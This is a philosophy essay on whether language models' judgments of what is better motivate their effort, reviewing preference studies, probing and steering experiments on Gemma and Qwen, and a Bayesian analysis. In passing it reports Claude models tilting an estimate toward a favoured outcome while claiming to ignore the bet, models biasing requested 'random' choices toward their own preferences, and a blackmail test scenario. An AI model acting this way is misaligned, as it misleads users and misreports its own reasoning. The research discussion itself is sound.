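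Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the rankings had little effect on performance. The first is that training to be helpful suppresses the models' preferences. A model that already tries to give every user a correct answer has little room to try harder for a good cause. If so, the preferences might have more effect in models with less of this training, or in tasks where it is unclear what would help the user.

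The other possibility is that the rankings reflect associations learned from text. If people mostly write approvingly about an entity, a model may rank it highly and recommend it without pursuing any goal. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect such associations. They deliberately kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the study provides little evidence of what models would do after reasoning about an outcome.

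Zhou and Ackerman's results are a problem for the simplest form of the first explanation. A plea for effort considerably improved their models' work, so training to be helpful hadn't already drawn out the best they could do. Concern for the 1,000 people could have improved the work too, but it didn't. However, the two studies used different tasks and may have used different models, and helpfulness may leave less room for improvement in a yes-or-no question than in an essay.

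Neither explanation makes the models amoralists. If training suppresses a preference, the model still has some motivation, but something stronger prevents it from showing. If the ranking is only an association, the model may not have made a judgment. An externalist who wants a counterexample to internalism needs a third explanation, in which the model does judge one entity to be better but has no desire to help it.

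### Persistence, estimates and "random" choices

Betley and colleagues tested frontier models and found larger effects. In their bitcoin task, in which every transfer failed, models made more attempts to send money to recipients they said they liked. The correlation between liking and attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, though, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The researchers call the experiment exploratory.

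Caution might also explain part of the pattern. GPT-5.5 refused to send money to Donald Trump's campaign in 47 of 50 runs, and to a Democratic campaign fund just as often. Excluding refusals still leaves runs in which a model complied reluctantly and gave up as soon as it had an excuse. Claude and Gemini were most persistent when the prompt let them choose the recipient. They were less persistent for the same recipients when a user made the choice, so liking the recipient can't fully explain their persistence.

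The bet about the giraffes' spots produced the largest effects. A model that ignored the bet would land on the good cause's side of the threshold half the time. The most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in about 90% of cases, while GPT-5.6 did so in about 58%.

In this bet, unlike in the original essay competition, the model's answer decides between a better outcome and a worse one. The bet involves something like effort, though it doesn't measure the quality of work, because models tended to reason longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side. Claude models often kept adjusting their assumptions about giraffes until the total came out on the good side, while insisting that they were ignoring the bet.

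It is less clear that the bias came from the models' judgment of the causes. The prompt labels the causes "good" and "bad", and the researchers didn't ask the models to rank them. The bias was at or near its strongest when the only consequence was that the user and his friend might have to run 200 meters naked. When the estimate decided whether the user or the friend would choose a charity, Claude models favored the user. Sympathy for the user therefore probably explains part of the effect, but it may not explain all of it, because models were still biased when the good cause was UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund.

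When users asked for a random choice between two leisure activities, models also favored the ones they had rated higher. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the correlation between its ratings and its choices was 0.82. When the model could use a clock as a source of randomness, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often checked the time before deciding which digits would count for which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

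Obedience can't explain this bias, because the users had asked for no preference. An aim of giving them a good weekend might explain it, since the model's ratings of what would benefit the users also helped predict its choices. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias when they reasoned as much as possible.

Outcomes mattered in these tasks but not in the writing tasks, and the most important difference may be the models tested. Running the essay competition with Claude Opus 4.8 would be a simple way to check. Effort may also matter, since making another transfer or changing an estimate may be easier than writing a better essay. But the models in the writing study could write better essays, and did so when users pleaded with them. Models may also avoid bad outcomes more than they pursue good ones. That would fit the results for harmful causes, but it can't fully explain the difference, because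 the bias in the estimates persisted in a version without a bad cause.

### Do models know what drives their choices?

A ranking can fail to predict behavior because the model isn't motivated by anything, or because something the ranking doesn't capture motivates it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the second kind of failure in medical decisions. They gave four model configurations patient descriptions and asked, in separate prompts, how likely each patient was to have a certain illness and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they worked out how bad each model would have to consider a missed illness, compared with a false alarm, for its decisions to make sense.

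Suppose a model, when asked, rates a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Ignoring the option to defer, it should diagnose the illness whenever the probability p is above 10%, because that is when 9p > 1 − p. If it makes the diagnosis only above 40%, its decisions treat a missed illness as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The ratio of 9 is its stated preference, and the ratio of 1.5 is its revealed preference.

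Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions were fairly but not perfectly coherent. All the models had trouble describing the trade-offs that explained their decisions and adopting different trade-offs when a prompt specified them. Revealed preferences predicted the models' actions substantially better than stated preferences did.

Results are similar in games with conflicting interests. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) assigned models 24 personas that cared to different degrees about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. They measured these priorities with 15 established tests from behavioral economics, then had the personas play three games. One was a public goods game, in which each player can keep money or pay into a fund that benefits everyone.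 The other two were about avoiding a shared disaster and using a shared resource.

In such games, a player's actions don't reliably show what she wants. She may cooperate out of kindness, because she expects a favor in return, or because she has misjudged her partner. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the players' priorities together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, including looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous move and choosing at random. Priorities measured with the economic tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but the description of a persona's behavior in one game helped predict its behavior in the others.

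The results from the games show that a questionnaire can miss a pattern in conduct. Paired choices might likewise measure something other than a model's motives. If so, they could fail to predict effort, as they did in the writing tasks, even in a model with stable motives. The games can't show that any model has motives of its own, since the personas got their priorities from a prompt.

Researchers worried that models don't live up to their stated values before these studies. In January 2025, Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra introduced ValueActionLens, which compares a model's stated values with the actions it selects when those values are relevant. But selecting an action from a description takes no effort, so this comparison is closer to a test of Advice than of Effort.

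*Motivation in Large Language Models* found that models' reports of how motivated they are align with their choices, which is evidence that some self-reports are accurate. When a reader raised this objection to Ackerman's post, he answered that his study kept the task the same and changed only the outcome. A model that reports liking one task more than another may just be predicting that it will do well at it. Someone can also love translating without caring what comes of the translation, so a link between liking a task and doing it doesn't show that judgments about outcomes motivate action.

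### What remains untested

None of these experiments tests Change, which is a notable gap, since Smith's main argument for internalism is about people who change their minds.

The tests of Effort also leave out some of what internalism requires. Zhou and Ackerman measured quality carefully but asked which outcomes the models preferred, rather than which were better. Slama and colleagues asked which entities do more good, but they used short questions and separate conversations and gave the models little room to reason. A better experiment would ask the model which outcome is better, give it time to think and run the improved essay competition, all in one conversation. After the essay is finished, when the question can no longer influence it, the researcher could also ask whether the model had believed in the sponsor.

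A comparison with people would also help. When a reader asked about one under Ackerman's post, Ackerman agreed that it would be useful but said it was beyond the study's scope and budget. If professional writers entered the same competition, with the same unlikely sponsor offering to save 1,000 lives, they might write no better than they would for no prize, because they doubt the offer or take pride in everything they write. Few philosophers would conclude from this that the writers don't care whether people live or die.

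## Is the ranking stored in the same internal state that drives choice?

A model that ranks the 1,000 people above the museum and also works harder for them could have a single state that both ranks and motivates, as defenders of besires would expect, or a judgment and a separate desire that happen to agree, as Humeans would expect. Its behavior might be the same either way, so researchers have to change the ranking or the motivation inside the model and see whether the other changes too, which is the Separation test. Nobody can do this very precisely in people, but anyone who has a model's weights can try it on the model.

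### Probes and steering

As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 5,376 of them per token in each of its 62 layers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a token with only three activations, 2, −1 and 3, and weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.2, the probe's score would be

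(0.5 × 2) + (1 × −1) + (0.2 × 3) = 0.6.

Researchers choose the probe's weights so that its scores match something they have already measured, such as how strongly the model favors each of several thousand tasks. They then test the probe on tasks they didn't use to choose the weights.

The weights also define a direction in which activations can change. Steering adds a multiple of the weights to the activations while the model runs, and the later layers compute from the changed values. In the example, adding the weights once gives activations of 2.5, 0 and 3.2 and raises the score to 1.89.

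A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. If pushing the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's behavior, the direction has some influence on that behavior.

### Which task would the model rather do?

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used both tools on a model's choices between tasks. They gave the model two requests at a time, such as a competition math problem and a funny story to write, and let it carry out whichever it chose. From these choices they fitted a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task, so the probe couldn't simply detect which of two options the model was about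 to pick.

For tasks left out of the training, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when whole topics were left out of the training. This second test matters because a probe could predict well on familiar topics just by recognizing them. For example, if Gemma likes writing fiction and dislikes harmful requests, a probe that only detects fiction will often be right. Both probes also beat one trained on the output of a separate program that encodes only the content of a text.

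Better evidence comes from experiments that change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated with the changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. In another test, the model received a ten-sentence biography to adopt. Only one sentence varied, making the character either fascinated or bored by some subject. The probe picked out the matching task from among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma.

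In the most striking test, Gilg and colleagues used an "evil" persona. They took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless request on the same topic for each, and showed Gemma compliant answers to both, presented as its own. With no persona prompt, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower on average. When the prompt told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, they scored 1.15 points higher. The probe trained on the separate text encoder scored the harmful versions lower in both conditions, by 3.23 points without the persona and 1.01 with it, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal in Gemma.

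This suggests that the assistant and the evil persona use the same internal scale but rank different tasks highest. However, the clean reversal appeared only in Gemma and only when the probe read the finished answers. When the probe read only the requests, and in Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not reverse. When the researchers created a sadistic character by retraining Qwen rather than prompting it, the assistant's probe was almost no use for predicting the sadist's preferences (r = −0.10).

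### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction influences choice by putting two tasks in a prompt, adding the direction to the activations for one task's words and subtracting it from the activations for the other's. They did this with 150 pairs at layer 23 of Gemma. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 0.01 when they steered most strongly against it to about 0.99 when they steered most strongly toward it. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The method worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

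In an earlier write-up of the project, steering changed the probability of choosing a task by only about 17 percentage points, even though the researchers had selected pairs on which Gemma was undecided. The effect was most likely weaker because of the layer they used. Their direction came from layer 31, close to where a probe predicts utilities best, but their later tests showed that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. The final experiment also steered up to twice as hard, but the effect in the earlier one had already peaked at half that strength, so strength probably doesn't explain the difference.

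Another of their experiments suggests why the later layers respond so little. The researchers ran the same pair of tasks in the opposite order, copied the activations at the end of that prompt, and pasted them into the original run. Gemma then switched its choice in 57% of cases. When they pasted in one layer at a time, the switch was most common between layers 28 and 34. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate the tasks in its middle layers and record a choice before the later ones. Changing the evaluation at layer 31 may come too late to have much effect on that choice. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it is a reason to distinguish a state that favors a task from a decision to do it.

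When the researchers steered Gemma's evil persona towards a harmless task, it chose that task. If steering had worked by making Gemma more obedient to its persona prompt, the persona should have leaned towards harmful tasks whichever task they steered it towards. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every alternative explanation of this kind, such as that the direction partly represents how much a task stands out in the prompt.

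Two further results limit what the steering shows. In a small trial with Qwen, steering changed choice by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma at the same strength, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better. When the researchers removed the direction from Gemma's activations, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. The direction can control Gemma's choices but isn't needed for them, probably because Gemma compares tasks along many directions at once.

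### Good and true on one scale

The same direction also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues tested everyday factual claims that the models reliably got right, presenting each claim either as something for the model to say or as an answer it had already given. True claims scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones in Gemma and 1.27 higher in Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed, a random true claim scores higher than a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

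Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had already reported a similar overlap in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and looked for the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and positions along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers. It also lined up with directions they found in other tasks. When the model judged claims about alphabetical order, its activations' positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with their positions along a direction fitted to those claims. The same comparison gave a correlation of 0.96 for judgments of whether words such as "gain" and "loss" are positive.

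Lu and colleagues call this direction the Valence-Assent Axis. They claim that it encodes what the model treats as good and which factual claims the model accepts, rather than what is actually good or true. In smaller models, the axis matched the models' own answers better than the correct ones. They found a comparable axis in all eight models they tested, and they claim that the directions for different tasks share a core, not that they are identical.

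Steering along the axis changed more than the final answer. When the researchers pushed Qwen towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it sometimes argued that "i" comes before "h" and then gave the wrong answer. Steering also changed which word the model chose from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The axis is therefore unlikely to be merely a readiness to say yes, since neither "correct" nor "incorrect" answers a yes-or-no question in that test.

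### Is a shared signal a besire?

One direction influences what a model chooses to do, and a similar one influences what it accepts as true. The two studies mostly used different models and didn't compare their directions, so they don't show whether these are the same signal. If they are, the results would favor besires, because a single signal might be acting as both belief and desire.

Even if the directions were the same, that wouldn't be enough to establish a besire. A besire is about one particular thing, such as Omar's carpet, but Lu and colleagues found a scale on which a model places many contents, from abortion to the alphabet. A librarian might put green stickers both on books she has checked against the catalogue and on books she wants to reorder. Checking a book is still different from wanting another copy, and the difference lies in what she does with each sticker. Humeans can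 accept that a model marks beliefs and desires with the same "favorable" signal, as long as the model can accept that an outcome is better without being disposed to bring it about.

The overlap with truth is a slight problem for defenders of besires, who think evaluative beliefs are special because they can motivate. Nobody thinks that believing "a" comes before "b" motivates anyone. If this belief has the same signal as the belief that saving lives is good, the signal can't be what makes the second belief motivating.

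The separation of true and false claims in Gemma also has a simpler explanation. Post-training rewards honest answers, so the assistant may prefer saying true things, just as it prefers harmless tasks. When a prompt gave Gemma the persona of a compulsive liar, the gap reversed, from +1.9 to −1.84, although the model presumably still had the information about which claims were true. The direction seems to follow what the current persona prefers to say, so it looks more like a preference about speaking than a mixture of belief and desire.

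### Seeking and avoiding

To count as a motive, a state must do more than influence a model's output. Williams proposes a stricter criterion in his review of functional valence, which covers states that play the role of pleasure and displeasure whether or not anyone consciously feels them. Such states must motivate in a particular direction, and more strongly as they become more intense. Pleasant ones make a creature continue or repeat what it is doing, and unpleasant ones make it stop or withdraw. Internalists can use this criterion without claiming that judgments involve pleasure. If judging the rescue of 1,000 people good motivates a model, some state must dispose it to bring the rescue about, not just to write about it warmly.

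Most of the studies that Williams reviews don't meet this standard. Researchers at Anthropic found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotions, and steering towards anger made its replies angrier. But steering towards either happiness or sadness made the model less likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario, so there was no simple pattern of approach and avoidance. Han and colleagues trained a small model to find rewarded squares in a maze and avoid penalized ones, and extracted a direction that separates success from failure. Steering towards failure made the model express doubt about its answers and keep correcting itself. Williams thinks this direction may only represent how well the model is doing, which a calm chess player can keep track of without pleasure or distress.

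Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and models used it more in the kinds of conversations they tended to rate as making them less happy. This resembles avoidance, but the effect was much stronger in some models than in others. Ren and colleagues also didn't steer the models or test whether they would prolong a conversation they rated highly. Models may also have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the low ratings and the early exits.

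Williams considers the steering by Gilg and colleagues the strongest evidence so far that a model compares options on a common scale that drives its choices. But he considers it only a weak sign of valence, because brains also have value scales unrelated to pleasure. He concludes that the evidence doesn't establish functional valence in language models and that the question remains open. The experiment is also a limited test of internalism, because Gemma had to do one of the two tasks. The steering shows that the direction affects which task Gemma selects, but not that Gemma would make any effort to get the task it favors.

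Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises another problem, which is that an emotion direction may represent something other than the emotion it is named for. Researchers find these directions by fitting them to human categories, and this will pick up anything that correlates with those categories. A direction for desperation may represent a situation in which an agent is running out of options. Steering along it could change behavior because it partly overlaps with the state that drives the behavior. The same might be true of a direction fitted to choices between tasks, which is more plausible given that Gemma chooses almost exactly as before when that direction is removed.

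Peiris also cites a result from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. In emotion probe readings, models' task preferences correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43), but their correlations with pleasantness ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. The models seem to have chosen tasks that engaged them, whether or not the associated emotions were pleasant. Williams mentions a similar separation in mammals, whose brains use different networks for liking something and for wanting it. States that normally go together can therefore have separate mechanisms. Humeans say the same of judgment and desire, though neither liking nor arousal is a judgment that something is good.

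### Choosing tasks and judging outcomes

The main limit of the work on Gemma is that the probe was trained on choices between tasks, so anything it found was bound to be related to choosing. Gilg and colleagues never asked Gemma which task was better, let alone whether it would be better for 1,000 people to live or for a museum to open. A translator may prefer translating poems to translating tax forms and have no view on whether the world needs more poems. By steering her towards tax forms, we could learn about her motives at work, but not whether her opinions about the world motivate her.

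Lu and colleagues have the opposite limitation. They started from judgments, including judgments about what society should allow, and found a state that drives them, but they measured only further answers and arguments. A model steered into supporting a policy had no opportunity to act on that support. The other study found a state that drives choices but did not measure judgment separately.

Researchers could begin to connect the outcome ranking to task choice with little work by using the task probe on descriptions of outcomes. If its scores for "1,000 people are saved from terminal illness" and hundreds of similar sentences matched the model's answers about which outcomes are better, the same scale might cover both tasks and outcomes. Gilg and colleagues suggest that such probes could measure how models value outcomes if they generalize that far. But a match wouldn't show that the model's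 judgments about outcomes affect its choices.

### The missing experiment

Neuropsychologists infer that two abilities are separate when one patient has lost only the first and another only the second, a pattern called a double dissociation. For example, some people with brain damage understand speech but barely produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little. A comparable experiment on a model would change its judgment of an outcome and measure its effort, then change its effort and measure its judgment.

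For the first half, the researcher with the museum would ask a model to compare many outcomes, fit utilities to its answers and train a probe to predict those utilities. She would then run the improved essay competition, in which winning brings about one outcome and losing the other. While the model reads about the museum, she would steer it along the probe's direction until it says funding the museum is better than saving the people. Before looking at the essays, she should check that steering hasn't also changed the model's beliefs about the facts, such as how many people would die.

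For the second half, she would start again with an unaltered copy and train it to write better when a museum stands to gain, using examples that never call anything better or worse. She would then ask which outcome is better. There are four possible combinations of results:

| Changing the judgment | Changing the effort | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Effort changes too | Judgment changes too | One state does both jobs, or two states closely affect each other |
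| Effort changes too | Judgment stays the same | The judgment produces a motive, either by itself or through a general desire to promote the good |
| Effort stays the same | Judgment changes too | The model's ranking reports what it wants |
| Effort stays the same | Judgment stays the same | Judging and wanting are separate, as Humeans expect |

Only the first combination would favor besires, and it wouldn't prove that they exist. If changing Omar's opinion of his carpet always changed his desire, and vice versa, he might have one state or two that always adjust to each other. To tell which is true of a model, researchers would have to trace the influence through its layers. If changing the judgment affected effort only through a later state, and researchers could block that state without altering the ranking, the judgment and the motive would be distinct.

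The last combination would be a problem for unconditional internalists if the model had made a real judgment and changing it produced no sign of a new motive. But a lack of effect can also mean that the researchers pushed in the wrong place. The earlier steering results, for example, greatly understated the direction's possible effect in Gemma. She should therefore show that the push that leaves the essays unchanged is strong enough to alter something else, such as the model's advice to a foundation. She should also compare it with a random push of the same strength, because steering can damage a model's writing whatever the direction represents. When Gilg and colleagues pushed somewhat harder than in their main experiment, about 10% of Gemma's outputs failed a coherence check.

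The experiment also needs a model whose effort already depends on outcomes. The seven models in Zhou and Ackerman's study wrote no better for the outcomes they ranked higher, so reversing the ranking in one of them would probably not affect its essays. Claude Opus 4.8 is a candidate because it made more attempts to send money to recipients it liked. Its weights aren't public, but Anthropic's researchers could run the experiment, and they have already steered other Claude models. However, the failure to steer Qwen suggests that the method may not work as well on larger models as it did on Gemma.

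## Can a model's behavior count as evidence for either view?

Suppose Anthropic's researchers ran that experiment and found that changing Claude's ranking of outcomes never changed how hard it worked to bring those outcomes about. Many philosophers would say this finding is about Claude and has no bearing on internalism, and they could give at least four reasons.

### Can a real case add anything to an imagined one?

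Internalism is a claim about what is possible, and philosophers usually test such claims by imagining cases like Patrick's. If Patrick is possible, unconditional internalism is false, whether or not any model behaves like him. An internalist who denies that Patrick really judges that he ought to help can say the same about the model.

But real cases have one advantage over invented ones, which can describe something impossible without anyone noticing. Svavarsdóttir stipulates that Patrick has his moral belief, but a novelist can also stipulate that a mathematician discovers the largest prime number. *Motivational Internalism and Amoralism* (2013) argues that examples of amoralists contain hidden assumptions that internalists can reject without presupposing their own view. Researchers who find an unmoved model observe its behavior instead of stipulating it. They may misdescribe it, but if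 it did make a moral judgment without any motivation, then that combination is possible. Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argued this way from patients with brain damage and called them "walking counterexamples". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* also accepts that evidence about people's capacities can challenge the strong form of internalism.

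The advantage doesn't extend to evidence in favor of internalism, because externalists can accept a connection that is universal but contingent.

Models that are motivated by their moral judgments would be some evidence for internalism if internalists defended their view as the best explanation of what we observe. *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (Roskies, 2006) attributes this kind of argument to Michael Cholbi, who thinks we should treat moral beliefs as intrinsically motivating because this best explains why they so often motivate people. Roskies prefers an anatomical explanation, in which a region at the front of the brain connects moral thinking to the systems for emotion and action, and an injury can break the connection. *Normative Judgments, Motivation and Evolution* adds an evolutionary explanation, in which our ancestors' judgments probably came to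 influence their motives directly because this was the more reliable way to plan and cooperate.

Models have neither this anatomy nor these ancestors. If their judgments motivated them anyway, neither explanation would apply, and Cholbi's would look better. However, models may have acquired the connection between judgment and motivation from us. An internalist like Jesse Prinz, whose thesis is about human psychology, could ignore models.

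### Copied from people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why we are "so reliably moved by our moral judgments". People's writing reflects this pattern, whatever explains it. In novels, diaries and news reports, someone who decides they ought to collect blankets for refugees usually goes on to do it. A model that predicts such texts well will write characters who usually act on their moral judgments, and its own persona may be one of them. The connection between the persona's judgments and its actions would then reflect a regularity in human life that the model had learned, and externalists never denied that regularity.

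Lederman and Mahowald suggest a rough test of whether a model's output is causally sensitive to some property of its training text. The output passes if a model trained on text with the property would reliably produce output that has it, and a model trained on text without the property would reliably produce output that lacks it. They apply the test to intelligibility, noting that a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. Nobody seems to have applied the test to the connection between judging and trying.

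*Motivation in Large Language Models* found that models' reports of their motivation match their choices between tasks. The same worry applies here, because people tend to do what they say they feel like doing, and a model could have learned this pattern from them.

A critic can explain the lack of a connection just as easily. Post-training rewards good work for every user, so a model may write equally good essays whatever it thinks of the prize. If copying explains one result and helpfulness explains the other, neither result is evidence about the nature of judgment.

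Copying a motive doesn't make it less real, though. A girl who learned from her parents to help strangers may still want to help them. An externalist can say the model has copied a general desire to promote the good. An internalist can say it has learned to make judgments, and that motivation comes with them. The copying objection therefore succeeds only against someone who infers "judgments necessarily motivate" directly from "the model's effort follows its judgments".

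Researchers can also check the helpfulness explanation by testing the same network before and after post-training. Before post-training, a model only continues documents, so they would have to present the essay competition as a document, perhaps a contest web page with the sponsor's offer at the top and an entry that breaks off after its title. If the prize affected the essays before post-training but not afterward, helpfulness would be a good explanation for the change.

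### Who decides what counts as a judgment?

The most serious objection is that researchers may settle the question by how they define "belief". Suppose a model says that saving the 1,000 people is better but never does anything to save them. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne points out that belief has long seemed connected with both speech and action, and argues that when the two conflict, only one of these connections can be part of what belief is. If that is the connection with speech, the model believes that saving them is better, and the case supports externalism. If it is the connection with action, the model probably doesn't believe this, so the case isn't a counterexample to internalism.

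This difficulty is especially acute for interpretationists, because the attitudes they ascribe depend on their standards for making sense of behavior. An interpreter who ascribes judgments about what is good only to systems that pursue most of what they judge good will never find a system that makes such judgments but acts on none of them. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people use many different standards when they attribute beliefs. If so, a model might count as making a judgment by the standards we apply to a consultant but not by those we apply to a friend.

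The word "desire" raises a similar problem. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses a view on which a system desires something if it meets enough conditions on a list. The conditions include a disposition to act in ways the system believes would bring the thing about, taking pleasure when the thing seems to be the case, and a disposition to believe that the thing is good. A researcher using this list would have to count the model's favorable judgment of the rescue as one sign that it wants the rescue, before looking at any essays.

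Friedman and Duede also doubt that current probes can distinguish belief from what Michael Bratman calls acceptance. A defense lawyer may accept, for a trial, that her client is innocent and plan her questions accordingly, without believing it. A model might likewise accept, when answering a questionnaire, that saving the people is better. A probe trained to detect what the model treats as true would probably respond to both belief and acceptance.

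An exchange between Cholbi and Roskies about the patients shows how to answer this objection. Cholbi holds that a person believes something only if she behaves as people who believe it characteristically do, and the patients don't behave like people who believe that stealing is wrong. Roskies asks what "characteristically" means. If it means that believers always have the corresponding motivation, Cholbi has assumed internalism. If it means that they usually have it, the patients may be exceptions.

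She also gives reasons, independent of the patients' motivation, for attributing beliefs to them. Cholbi had suggested that they reason only hypothetically, like someone who accepts that if it is wrong to enslave people, it is also wrong to sell them. Roskies replies that such a person couldn't answer whether it is wrong to sell people, but the patients answer that question as everyone else does.

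Researchers can look for similar signs in a model, such as whether it applies its ranking to new cases, draws consequences from it and revises it when someone finds a flaw in its reasons. They can also use Friedman and Duede's distinction between beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, and acceptances, which change with the practical stakes. If a model ranks the people first when nothing depends on its answer, but ranks the museum first when the user works there, it probably just accepts whichever ranking suits the conversation. None of these signs is conclusive, but researchers can check all of them without knowing how hard the model works on the people's behalf.

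One of Roskies's arguments doesn't transfer to models. She says we should trust the patients' reports as much as anyone else's unless we have an independent reason to treat them differently. That seems right for people who held the same beliefs before their injuries. But we have an independent reason to doubt a model's reports, because engineers trained it to produce the sentences people produce.

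### Saving the theory

Either side can also keep its theory by rejecting an assumption behind its prediction. For example, if the essays come out equally good, an internalist can reject one of the five assumptions behind hers.

Internalists have done this with the patients too. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* suggests that the patients make weaker judgments than other people, so their motives are also weaker and are outweighed by their desires for bigger and quicker rewards. Other internalists limit the thesis to people who are rational or psychologically normal, and a model could plausibly be neither. Externalists can likewise account for any motivated model by attributing to it a general desire to promote the good.

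Changing an assumption to keep a theory can be legitimate. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. They later explained Mercury's unexpected motion the same way, proposing a planet called Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. Both proposals were legitimate because astronomers could work out where to look for the planets.

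Internalists can meet this standard by saying what else should be true of the model. If they think its judgments are weak, they should expect it to abandon them easily when a user objects. If they think it is irrational, they should expect it to ignore its own conclusions in other tasks too. If they think its ranking was insincere, the ranking should fail the tests for judgment just described. An excuse that yields no such prediction protects internalism but makes it uninformative about models.

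### What a null result is worth

The four objections don't show that a result is worthless as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a way to measure its strength. A result favors the theory that made it more probable, by the ratio of its probabilities under the two theories. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose an effort experiment finds no effect. Let the chance of this result be 0.1 if unconditional internalism is true and the ranking is a sincere judgment. It isn't zero, because the experiment could miss a weak motive. Let the chance be 0.6 if externalism is true and the ranking is a sincere judgment. If the ranking isn't a sincere judgment, the two views have nothing different to say about it, so let the chance be 0.8 under both. If s is the probability that the ranking is a sincere judgment, then

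P(null | internalism) = 0.1s + 0.8(1 − s)

P(null | externalism) = 0.6s + 0.8(1 − s).

| Probability of a sincere judgment (s) | Null result under internalism | Null result under externalism | Ratio in favor of externalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 |

Someone undecided between the two views would become 54% confident in externalism if s is 0.2, and 78% confident if s is 0.9. The experiment and its result are the same in both cases. The difference comes entirely from the strength of the case for calling the ranking a judgment, which limits how strong the evidence can be.

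Philosophers would choose very different values for s. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that probabilistic mappings learned from data fully characterize what models do, and that any appearance that they mean something is derived. On his view, s should be close to zero. But the point about mappings doesn't establish this by itself. Millière and Buckner (2026) warn in *The Philosophy of Language Models* against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model can do nothing sophisticated because engineers trained it to predict tokens. Keshet also needs his further claim that real agency requires underived intentionality, which interpretationists reject. An interpretationist impressed by Smolin and Wilder's results might start at 0.5 or above for a capable model whose ranking stays stable and shapes its advice.

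Repeating the experiment does not necessarily strengthen the evidence for externalism. Suppose seven models all show no effect, which is roughly what Zhou and Ackerman found, and that either all seven rankings are sincere judgments or none are, with the results otherwise independent. With s at 0.9, the seven null results together favor externalism by only 2.2 to 1, which is less than a single null result did. With s at 0.2, the ratio is 1.03 to 1. This is because seven null results have a probability of about 0.21 if the rankings aren't judgments (0.8 to the seventh power), but only about 0.03 if they are judgments and externalism is true. A long run of null results is therefore mainly a reason to think that the models weren't making judgments.

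The example also shows when an internalist may reasonably doubt the model's sincerity. If her confidence that the ranking was a judgment started at 0.9, a single null result should reduce it to about 0.53, because sincere judgments account for 0.09 of the 0.17 probability in the table. The result is still evidence against internalism, since its probability was 0.17 under internalism and 0.62 under externalism.

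With s at 0.9, if the model did work harder, the result would favor internalism by 0.83 to 0.38, or 2.2 to 1. An externalist who thinks that models copy the human pattern can remove this advantage by predicting, as the internalist does, that a sincerely judging model will work harder with probability 0.9. The ratio then becomes 1 to 1, but a null result no longer favors her either. She has to decide before the experiment whether she expects the copying. The same applies to deferred internalists, who allow for unmoved individuals. If they expect a null result exactly as often as externalists do, it can't distinguish deferred internalism from externalism, whatever the value of s.

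### Questions that don't need the word "judgment"

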